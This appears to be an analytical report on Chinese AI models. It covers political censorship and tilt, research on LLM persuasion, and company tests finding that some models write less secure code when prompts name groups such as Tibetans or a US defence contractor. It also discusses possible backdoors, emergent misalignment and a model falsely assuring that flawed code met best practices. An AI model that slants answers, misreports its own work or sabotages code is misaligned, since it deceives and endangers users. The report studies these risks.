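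CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about a Chinese subject and a similar one about somewhere else. For example, it paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a set of 96 human scores. On the core political pairs, the scores of DeepSeek's answers about Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by about 45 points. The students' results were all within one point of those of the American models they came from.

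The experiment was worth running, although some commenters on cgorlla's post called the result self-evident because a model can hardly learn to censor Tiananmen from exercises in option pricing. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" found that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from unrelated data, even sequences of numbers. That effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same original model, which was not true of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Gorlla thinks transfer is most likely between a Chinese teacher and a Chinese student, and CTGT plans to test this next with a student such as Qwen.

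The result is therefore reassuring for a bank that trains an American model on DeepSeek's financial reasoning. It has little bearing on Airbnb or Cursor, which started from Chinese weights. It also doesn't cover a company that trains a general chatbot on DeepSeek's answers to all kinds of questions, including ones about Chinese history, because the chatbot could learn the official answers directly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship.

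CTGT also has a commercial interest, though a less direct one than Interpretic's. It builds customised models for finance and other regulated industries, where, according to Gorlla, worries about Chinese models have left companies "stuck in paralysis". Evidence that distillation is safe could help CTGT win those customers, although Albergotti reports that the models it currently sells do not use Chinese ones. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code.

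### What adopters are likely to do

The evidence that the tilt persists and the evidence that it can be removed come mostly from different kinds of adopters. Interpretic and Nous Research set out to remove the tilt, and probably succeeded for most of the behaviour they measured. Abeja wanted a small model that worked well in Japanese. Most companies are likely to be closer to Abeja, because they choose a Chinese model for its price and performance and then train it on their own documents. For example, a delivery company that tests whether its model can count stock has no reason to ask it about Xinjiang.

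*Guided Intelligence* argues that removing the tilt takes more time, money and knowledge of China than most developers have. It adds that European law may discourage companies from trying, since a company that substantially retrains a model can take on a provider's heavier legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The cost argument is weaker than it was, because Nous Research modified a model using only about 53 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with the trillions used in pre-training, and anyone can now download the result. But that helps only people who want this particular model and know that they need a modified one.

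Adaptation can also introduce new censorship. *Guided Intelligence* describes models, built on DeepSeek by Indian companies, that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. It also reports tests of a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5. In English, the model gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and cited the government's denials. These developers may have added the behaviour themselves, or it may have generalised from Qwen's tendency to defer to governments. Asking the original Qwen2.5 the same questions in Arabic would help to distinguish these explanations.

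## Do tilted or withheld answers change what people believe?

If a student in Ohio asks a Chinese model for help with an essay on Taiwan, the answer might affect her in three ways. It might persuade her that Taiwan belongs to China. It might leave her opinion unchanged but omit the island's move from martial law to democracy, so she never learns about it. Or she might learn the facts, keep her opinion, and still copy the word "reunification" into her essay, although the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. Researchers have studied persuasion far more than omission or the spread of official vocabulary.

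### Why censorship can work in plain sight

The political scientist Margaret Roberts has explained why censorship often works inside China even when it is obvious, and her explanation may also apply to a Chinese model's refusals. Her book *Censored*, as New Books Network summarises it, describes two methods that don't depend on fear. Friction makes information take more time or money to reach, and flooding distracts people or dilutes the information with other material. She told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that both methods steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious to them. A chatbot's refusal is a kind of friction, because the user has to look somewhere else, while a long answer about the government's achievements is more like flooding.

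Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would read blocked news if access were free. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave some university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship, while others kept the ordinary Chinese internet. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* puts the number of students at 1,400.

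Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Some also received temporary encouragement to visit blocked foreign news sites, and they kept reading them after the encouragement ended. What they read had a lasting effect on their beliefs. According to the American Economic Association, they became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave China.

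The student in Ohio can get uncensored information much more easily. She already uses uncensored search engines and may have heard about Tiananmen at school. But she may not check a fluent answer against other sources, and Chen and Yang's result suggests that access to them won't by itself make her do so.

### When people notice

Censorship can also lead people to the information it hides. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users downloaded VPNs, tools that route traffic around the block. The VPNs also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, according to the Open Technology Fund. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* reports that these users quickly moved from pictures of pop stars to banned political material.

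This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it seems. Nearly half of the people who had been posting to Instagram from mainland China stopped. Those who continued mostly wanted to keep using an app they liked, and they came across the political material afterwards. A crisis can have a similar effect, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*.

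Roberts's review *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) argues that people resist censorship when they know about it, have a reason to want the information, and have the means to get it. Users outside China nearly always have the means, but they may not notice what a fluent answer leaves out. If Roberts is right, a model that tilts its answers could keep more readers from the facts than one that refuses to answer.

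Knowing about the censorship doesn't seem to deter customers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models became competitive worldwide, although commentators in 2023 expected censorship to hold them back. Their success may only mean that few customers ask about Chinese politics, and it is not evidence that the official line convinces anyone.

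### Models told to persuade

Language models can change political opinions when someone instructs them to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue, then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

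In the last of the three experiments, commercial models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations typically lasted about nine minutes. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Special training raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, so persuading people doesn't require a very large model.

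Much of the persuasion came from facts, or apparent facts. Models told to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The extra claims were often wrong. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its instructions emphasised facts.

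In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had roughly 2,300 participants (Particle.news, *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*) and found a shift of nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes (PsyPost, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points (Particle.news). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

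*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that the models in this study also became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1's stock slogans about Taiwan are unpersuasive, because they give a doubtful reader almost nothing to consider. A detailed answer that uses only facts favourable to Beijing could persuade more people.

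*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. In it, 299 American Democrats and Republicans used a neutral, liberal or conservative version of GPT-3.5 and weren't told it might be biased. In one task, they learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated the model like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the subject was. Their opinions tended to move towards the model's side, though not in every group.

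In the other task, participants divided a city's budget and then discussed it with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness. Chinese models tilt their answers similarly when they discuss Xinjiang mainly in terms of economic growth. The sample was small, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

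### Models with no instruction to persuade

These experiments probably overstate the effect of a typical conversation with a released Chinese model. The researchers chose one issue and made the model argue about it for several minutes. A real user might get two slanted sentences about Taiwan in an answer about semiconductors, then read something different in a newspaper.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches this situation. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write some summaries as a historian and teacher, with no political instruction, and others from a liberal or conservative point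 of view.

Readers then answered questions on related issues, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia and 3.57 for those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries. This difference is small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and roughly half the effect of the deliberately liberal summaries. The experiment shows that ordinary differences in framing can shift opinions without false statements or an attempt to persuade. It doesn't show which account was neutral, because Wikipedia has its own framing. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that such effects could add up for people who use chatbots often. They could also fade between conversations, and the experiment did not test repeated use.

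A model may have more influence when it helps people write. In an early experiment with more than 1,500 participants, people who used an assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph taking the assistant's side, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found in two experiments with 2,582 participants that people's own attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

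Most participants in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not notice the writing assistant's bias. That makes writing tools built on Chinese models worth testing, since Ozerov found official wording about Taiwan in routine tasks. But the experiment used an assistant deliberately biased on the issue people were writing about, which would seldom happen to someone drafting a sales email with Qwen.

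### Would people discount a Chinese model?

Users might resist a model they know is Chinese. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults in April 2026. Each participant debated a chatbot that the researchers introduced as either American or Chinese. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's initial view. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

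Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Labelling the chatbot "Chinese" made no significant difference to this shift, although people trusted its intentions slightly less before the conversation. The result may not apply to Chinese politics, because a Chinese company had no obvious reason to mislead anyone on either topic. An American might accept a Chinese chatbot's views on social media and still distrust its account of Xinjiang.

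A more pointed warning did reduce persuasion, though most of it remained. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT tried to correct it. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their own party. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more.

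The two results are compatible. The strong warning changed opinions by about 0.22 standard deviations, and Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst designed their experiment to detect effects of 0.28 or more, so they could have missed an effect of similar size. People also learn what to look for from a warning about partisan bias, but not from a country of origin.

Other experiments give less reason to rely on warnings. In Fisher and colleagues' study, people who recognised the model's bias seemed to follow it as much as those who did not, although the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warning people before or after they wrote also failed to prevent the shift in their attitudes. A label on a Chinese model might help a little, but it probably wouldn't cancel out the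 effect of its tilted answers.

### The experiment nobody has published

No experiment published in 2026 or earlier seems to have measured whether a Chinese model's own tilt changes people's views of China. Hackenburg and colleagues included several versions of Qwen in their persuasion research, but they told the models what to argue about British politics. A DeepSeek-based chatbot has also made people in China more willing to eat genetically modified food, but that is little evidence of how a chatbot would affect views on Taiwan. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably than Western models did, and called for research on whether such favouritism affects people's beliefs.

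Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily by adapting the design of *Foreign influencer operations* (2026). In that study, participants watched real TikTok videos from Chinese state media, pro-China influencers or unrelated accounts. They then gave their views of China and had the chance to sign a petition commemorating Tiananmen. Researchers could replace the videos with conversations with Qwen and another model.

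To measure the effect of Qwen's tilt, a study needs to compare people who talk to Qwen with people who talk to another model. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy with one of six models, and about 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The models did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs. If people changed their minds about China after talking to Qwen, they might have done the same after talking to any well-informed model.

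Until someone does this, the best guess is that one tilted answer has a small effect on most readers, closer to Shu and colleagues' result than to a ten-point shift. The effect is probably larger on subjects readers know little about. A European who has followed Taiwan's elections can check a slanted answer against more knowledge than one asking about a disputed reef for the first time. Someone who reads the same framing every week might also change more than a one-conversation experiment would show. Kao (2026), in *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, used a better design for studying repeated exposure, paying participants to follow a Beijing-backed media group during Taiwan's 2020 election.

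### Missing topics and official words

Persuasion experiments could miss most of the effect of an omission. If a model's briefing on Xinjiang leaves out the detention camps, a reader may keep the same opinion of China, when a fuller account would have changed it. Chen and Yang's experiment is the better guide because it measured what happened when people received information that censorship had kept from them. To measure the effect of a chatbot's omissions, researchers would have to test what users know as well as what they think.

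The risk is greatest when someone relies on a model to decide what to read. An analyst who asks for the ten most important stories about China may never see one that the model leaves out, whereas someone who asks directly about the Xinjiang camps already knows there is something to find out.

People can adopt political vocabulary without changing their minds. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Chinese AI platforms such as DeepSeek and Qwen help Beijing reduce Taiwan's politics to a choice between unification and independence. Many views in Taiwan don't fit that choice, so asking people only which side they support misses those views. This form of influence is plausible, but Carnegie doesn't measure how many people adopt the wording or whether it affects their judgement.

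Like other kinds of tilt, this vocabulary appears mostly in Chinese answers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) labelled 6.8% of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese as propaganda, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and almost none of either model's English answers. Both models' Chinese answers contained official terms that readers unfamiliar with Chinese politics might not recognise. A translator or a reporter working from Chinese sources is therefore more likely to pass these terms on than the student in Ohio. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing articles that people write with and without a Chinese model, since the wording could differ even if the writers' opinions stay the same.

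## Are security flaws triggered by political words a form of sabotage?

A Chinese model's politics may also affect its nonpolitical work. Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when their instructions mention a client, place or group that Beijing dislikes. This resembles the imagined login page, which had a flaw only when the instructions named one particular customer.

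These flaws fit the definition of neither overt alignment nor hidden sabotage. They are not overt alignment, because no published rule requires them and a user can't discover them by asking the model about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Sabotage has to be deliberate, and none of the three companies has shown that anyone built the flaws in on purpose. They are more likely an accident of training, and the evidence that they depend on political words at all is weaker than the headlines suggest.

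### Tibet, Falun Gong and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its released weights so that DeepSeek's own filters could not interfere. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. Before each task, they told R1 in one sentence that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and added a type of client ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both.

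They tried 121 versions of the sentence, including one with nothing added, and gave R1 each task five times with each version. This produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and by that check the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

With no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model, so R1's baseline was not unusually high. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but 27.2% is the only rate of insecure code it gives for an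 added phrase.

The 27.2% is less convincing because the researchers had 120 added phrases to pick from. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers. Even if the added words had no effect, one group of 250 would come out this much worse than another 1–2% of the time, so one or two of the 120 phrases should show a gap this large by chance. The general claims about Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong are probably more reliable, because each presumably combines the answers to several versions, but outsiders can't check them without the rates.

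CrowdStrike also reports that when asked for payment code for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, read users' data insecurely, and produced code that was not valid PHP. Its answer included an assurance that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a Uyghur website in a prompt with several sensitive terms. R1 built a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the administrators' page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but the researchers considered them much milder.

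### Qwen3-Coder and the two defence contractors

In October 2026, Hirundo, which sells corrected versions of open models, published a narrower test with a better measure of security (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*). Hirundo ran one small Alibaba model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on its own machines and had it write the same web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that named the client. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo then launched each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security, counting an app as hackable only if an attack worked.

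The model wrote 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral clients, where the instructions either named nobody or mentioned a local football fan club. For a smaller test with an added instruction to write secure code, it wrote 70 apps per description. Hirundo repeated everything with a modified version of the model. A Russian news report, SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026), gives the percentages:

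| Clients compared | What Hirundo counted | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US v Chinese defence contractor | Hackable apps | 70% v 59% | 56% v 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group v neutral clients | Apps that leaked users' secrets | 47% v 37% | 26% v 30% |
| US defence contractor v neutral clients, with an instruction to write secure code | Hackable apps | 74% v 59% | 49% v 48% |

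In the most common flaw, the app checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user, so anyone with an account could read everyone's secrets.

*Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) points out that the gap between the two contractors is statistically significant, but that more than half of the apps failed even in the best case. American models have a similar problem. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google produced code that both worked and avoided the intended flaw in only 24% to 36% of answers. A defence contractor would have to check the code whichever of these models it used.

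The size of the gap is also uncertain. With 190 apps per client, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from less than 2 points to more than 20. The test also covered only one model, one kind of app and clients at the political extremes, such as a US defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Starting with such clients is a sensible way to find out whether a gap exists, but the result doesn't show how large it would be for an ordinary client, such as a dentist in Ohio.

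### What happened when Hirundo changed the weights

Hirundo says it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without using any coding tasks or client descriptions from the experiment. SecurityLab reports that the share of answers Hirundo judged censored or slanted fell from 46.6% to 4% on Hirundo's own set of 500 sensitive questions. The security gaps also disappeared. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness was in the weights and that removing the alignment fixed it.

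The test shows that the weights were responsible, since Hirundo ran the model itself without any filter from Alibaba. The claim about the fix is less certain. For the two contractors, the gap shrank from 11 points to 1, but with groups of 190, chance could easily produce a 10-point change. The same is true of the test with the security instruction. Only the Hong Kong gap changed by more than chance would readily explain.

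The code for neutral clients, such as a football club, also seems to have improved, with leaks falling from 37% to 30%. Since these clients are not political, either political training had made the original model slightly worse at programming for everybody, or Hirundo's edit changed more than politics. A useful control would be to make the same kind of edit on an unrelated subject, such as the model's views on food, and then run the same attacks.

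Hirundo gains if customers believe that Chinese models are dangerous and that it can repair them. It has published the modified model, so others can repeat the attacks. The tests could not reveal anyone's intentions, and Luria does not claim to know them. Luria writes that the customer ends up with the same weaker app "whatever the cause".

### Do other tests find the same thing?

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives some support. The company, a large contractor to the US government, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told it was for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, and the other two models' scores rose by 20% and 5%. The score of the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, stayed about the same, and Claude's did not rise.

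Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so often. That leaves about 200 scored tests per model, spread over many tasks and 27 client descriptions, so a 5% increase could easily be noise. Booz Allen also writes in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the China-related requests in all cases, but the chart of refusal rates there has values far below 100%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives refusal rates ranging from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5.

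Two companies that tested Qwen3-Coder did at least find a gap in the same direction. The increase was 130% in one test and 19% in the other, but the companies used different tasks and measured different things.

An attempt to replicate the DeepSeek result failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, developed with a collaborator in a training programme for AI safety researchers:

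- They copied the published method with two of the political phrases and a control, on 20 tasks repeated five times.
- They replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw.
- They checked whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 problems from an existing security test and graded them by static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

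None of these made a noticeable difference. Even a long description of a company promoting Falun Gong's ideology had no visible effect on R1's coding. R1 began to refuse only when the researchers added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

The four failures are weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than they seem. The direct copy had only 100 answers per phrase. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, a test of that size would find a significant difference less than a third of the time. The tasks were also so hard, or the judge so strict, that about 85% of the answers counted as vulnerable without a political phrase, so a phrase could do little to raise the rate. The static analysis may have missed the relevant flaws. When Hirundo ran a static scanner on 1,840 of its apps, the scanner flagged two, while real attacks succeeded against 1,144.

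gersonkroiz is careful about this, and says that missing details in the original study and the pair's lack of a security background could explain the failure. Hirundo's result is in dispute as well. SecurityLab reports that an independent check cast doubt on its conclusions, and that researchers disagree about whether politics or ordinary sloppiness caused Qwen's flaws.

### Three possible causes

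Suppose the gaps are real. Someone could have designed them, they could be a side effect of political training, or the model could have picked them up from ordinary text. These explanations predict different things:

| Cause | Clients who should get worse code | Models that should do it | If someone removes the political training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Valuable targets, such as ministries and defence contractors | The sabotaged model and copies of it | The gap could remain |
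| Side effect of political training | Groups the model learned to treat as forbidden or hostile | Models with that training, but not their earlier versions | The gap should shrink |
| Associations in ordinary text | Anyone whom the text links with conflict, crime or poor code | Many models, including American ones | The gap should mostly remain |

Deliberate sabotage is a poor explanation for these flaws. A saboteur would want a flaw that only they could use, but any criminal with an account could exploit the missing check in Hirundo's apps. The saboteur would also gain little, since 70 of every 100 apps for the US contractor were hackable, and about 59 would have been hackable if the client had been Chinese. A state planning such sabotage would presumably also want its own contractors to get safer code than that.

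R1's behaviour towards Falun Gong makes even less sense as sabotage. According to CrowdStrike, the model refused to write code for the group 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. A refusal pushes the user to another model, and it is overt alignment because the user sees it at once.

A clever saboteur could choose a small, unreliable effect because it looks like an accident, and no test of average code quality can rule that out. But the same explanation would fit almost any pattern of mistakes in any model, so the pattern itself can't count as evidence of such sabotage.

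CrowdStrike favours the explanation that the flaws are a side effect of political training. The company considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and then behaved badly when they appeared in a prompt. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

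Betley and colleagues found that training a model on bad code gave it bad opinions. This is suggestive, but in DeepSeek's case the effect would have run the other way, with political training causing bad code, and only near certain words. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* is a little closer because it concerns training about refusals. It found that models trained never to refuse sometimes become misaligned in other ways, and that one of them, Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users. The match is still imperfect, because DeepSeek's political training would have taught it to refuse. A direct test would be to train a clean model to follow the party line, with no code in the training data, and then measure how secure the apps it writes for a Uyghur client are.

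A Booz Allen test suggests another way that training about refusals could make code worse. MiniMax M2.5's reasoning mentioned a rule against helping with military systems and went back and forth on whether to refuse, but the model then wrote the program anyway. The code relied on six software components that did not exist. This is a single example, and the rule is not particularly Chinese, since American companies also restrict military uses.

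Ordinary training text could explain the flaws without any political training. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a summary of an earlier account of the DeepSeek research, lists the Islamic State among the groups that received more flawed code. Beijing opposes the Islamic State, but so does nearly everyone who writes about it in any language. A model could learn from such text to associate the group with harm, even if no Chinese regulator were involved.

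Context can also affect security for reasons unrelated to politics. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) found that AI coding agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the surrounding code was insecure, apparently because they used it as a template. In real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings reached 35.4%. In about 70% of cases, the agents could recognise the flaw they had introduced, so a model's ability to recognise flaws in its own code is not enough to show sabotage.

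Hirundo's edit is slight evidence that political training causes the flaws, mainly because of the Hong Kong result. It isn't conclusive, because the edit may also have weakened associations that Qwen learned in pre-training. Requesting the same apps from a version of Qwen without the political post-training would help to separate the two explanations.

### Would an American model do it too?

If American models have similar gaps, ordinary text becomes a much better explanation. There is little published evidence on this. Claude showed no increase in security flaws in Booz Allen's comparison, but the client was a US federal agency, which an American model is unlikely to treat as hostile. Testing whether Claude writes worse code for the Chinese government would reveal more. Booz Allen included a Chinese central government agency among the 27 clients in its test, but its main comparison covers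 only the American agency.

CrowdStrike also tested Western models and reports that they almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong, but not how secure that code was. It gives their rates of insecure code only for prompts with no added details. It also tested a Llama model distilled from R1 and found that the political effects were often more extreme than in R1. Llama may have picked up this pattern from R1's answers or had it before distillation. Publishing the original Llama's results for prompts with the same political phrases would show which.

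### Has anyone found a deliberate implant?

None of these public investigations found a deliberate implant in a released Chinese model. Booz Allen says the models it tested "did not generate backdoors" and, according to Help Net Security, describes its results as a snapshot from a single experiment. Luria nevertheless calls both earlier studies "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company makes.

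The investigations were not well suited to finding a hidden implant. They compared average code quality across phrases that the researchers thought of in advance. Such a test would detect a broad bias against Tibet, but it would miss an implant triggered by the name of one particular power company unless somebody happened to try that name.

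## Does open tilt make hidden sabotage unnecessary?

A state that wants to influence people through open-weight models has good reasons to rely on political tilt. Chinese companies already train for it, because a public chatbot has to pass political tests before it can launch in China. When a company publishes the same weights abroad, the state pays almost nothing extra, and nobody has to hide a trigger or keep a secret. Each download takes the tilt to another user, and some of it can survive when a company builds its own product on the model. Sabotage could destroy the trust that adoption depends on, and Webster thinks that even a cyber catastrophe merely blamed on a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, as Covid did. If this argument is right, a state that can tilt its models openly has no need to sabotage them.

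Many people accept parts of this argument, but nobody prominent seems to have published all of it. Sarah Cook, an independent researcher, comes close in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). She writes that the slant in Chinese models is "not accidental" and that China's leaders see AI exports as a strategic tool for expanding their influence over the world's information. But she doesn't present tilt as a replacement for sabotage. In the same article, she warns about security weaknesses and says someone could later activate widely used models for influence operations around elections.

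US officials also worry about tilt. Albergotti reports, citing CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla, that their "bigger fear" is that heavy use of Chinese models could gradually bring American society closer to Beijing's worldview. "Bigger" here is relative to refusals to discuss Tiananmen, not to backdoors, which officials also fear. Albergotti notes that nobody has produced solid evidence of a backdoor.

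Other analysts don't treat tilt and sabotage as alternatives. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two ways Chinese AI threatens the United States. The Chinese Communist Party can use AI systems directly, for hacking or propaganda, for example. Chinese systems can also spread around the world and carry ideology, security weaknesses and dependence with them, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Remler therefore expects tilt and insecure software to arrive together. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

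In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) lists four threats, none of which is political tilt: poisoned models, intelligence collection, help for criminals and other attackers, and economic harm to American AI companies.

### Unnecessary or unwise?

The argument contains two reasons against sabotage, and only one depends on tilt. The first is that sabotage would endanger trust. If so, it would be equally unwise for a state whose models had no political slant. The second is that open tilt makes sabotage unnecessary, which is true only if tilt would achieve what sabotage would otherwise have achieved.

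If Alibaba removed all political slant from the next Qwen, a Chinese intelligence agency that wanted to change how foreigners write about Taiwan might have more reason to plant a backdoor in it, because a concealed slant could partly replace the visible one. If the agency wanted submarine plans, it would have no more reason than before, since Qwen's answers about Taiwan never helped it get them.

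So whether tilt can replace sabotage depends on what the state wants:

| Aim | Does tilt serve it? | Would sabotage serve it? | Does tilt replace sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of speech at home | Yes | Hardly | There is little to replace |
| A better image abroad | Perhaps a little | Perhaps, through a concealed slant | Mostly |
| Technological dependence | No | No | No, and the state needs neither |
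| Intelligence collection | No | Yes | No |
| Disruption in a crisis | No | Yes, if the trigger worked | No |

### Speech at home and image abroad

Companies censor their models largely for the Chinese market. Censorship in the weights matters most when people run a model on their own machines, where no company filter can block its answers. The government has its own reasons to want models that can run locally. In the Jamestown Foundation article *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) point out that ministries, banks and the military can use downloaded models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. Foreign suppliers cannot then cut off their access.

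Sabotage would do little to control what Chinese people read. A flaw in published weights would also endanger the Chinese ministries and banks that use the model, unless its trigger was too narrow to affect them or the developer secretly gave them a clean copy.

The effect on China's image abroad is less certain. One tilted answer probably changes most readers' views only slightly, and the release of a good free model may do more for China than anything the model writes about Xinjiang. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists prestige as one of five explanations for open release. It says DeepSeek's model caused technology stocks to lose about $1 trillion in value in January 2025. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a 29-country AI organisation and 5,000 training places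 for people from developing countries. China could gain this kind of goodwill from a model without political tilt, and might gain more if journalists had no censorship to report.

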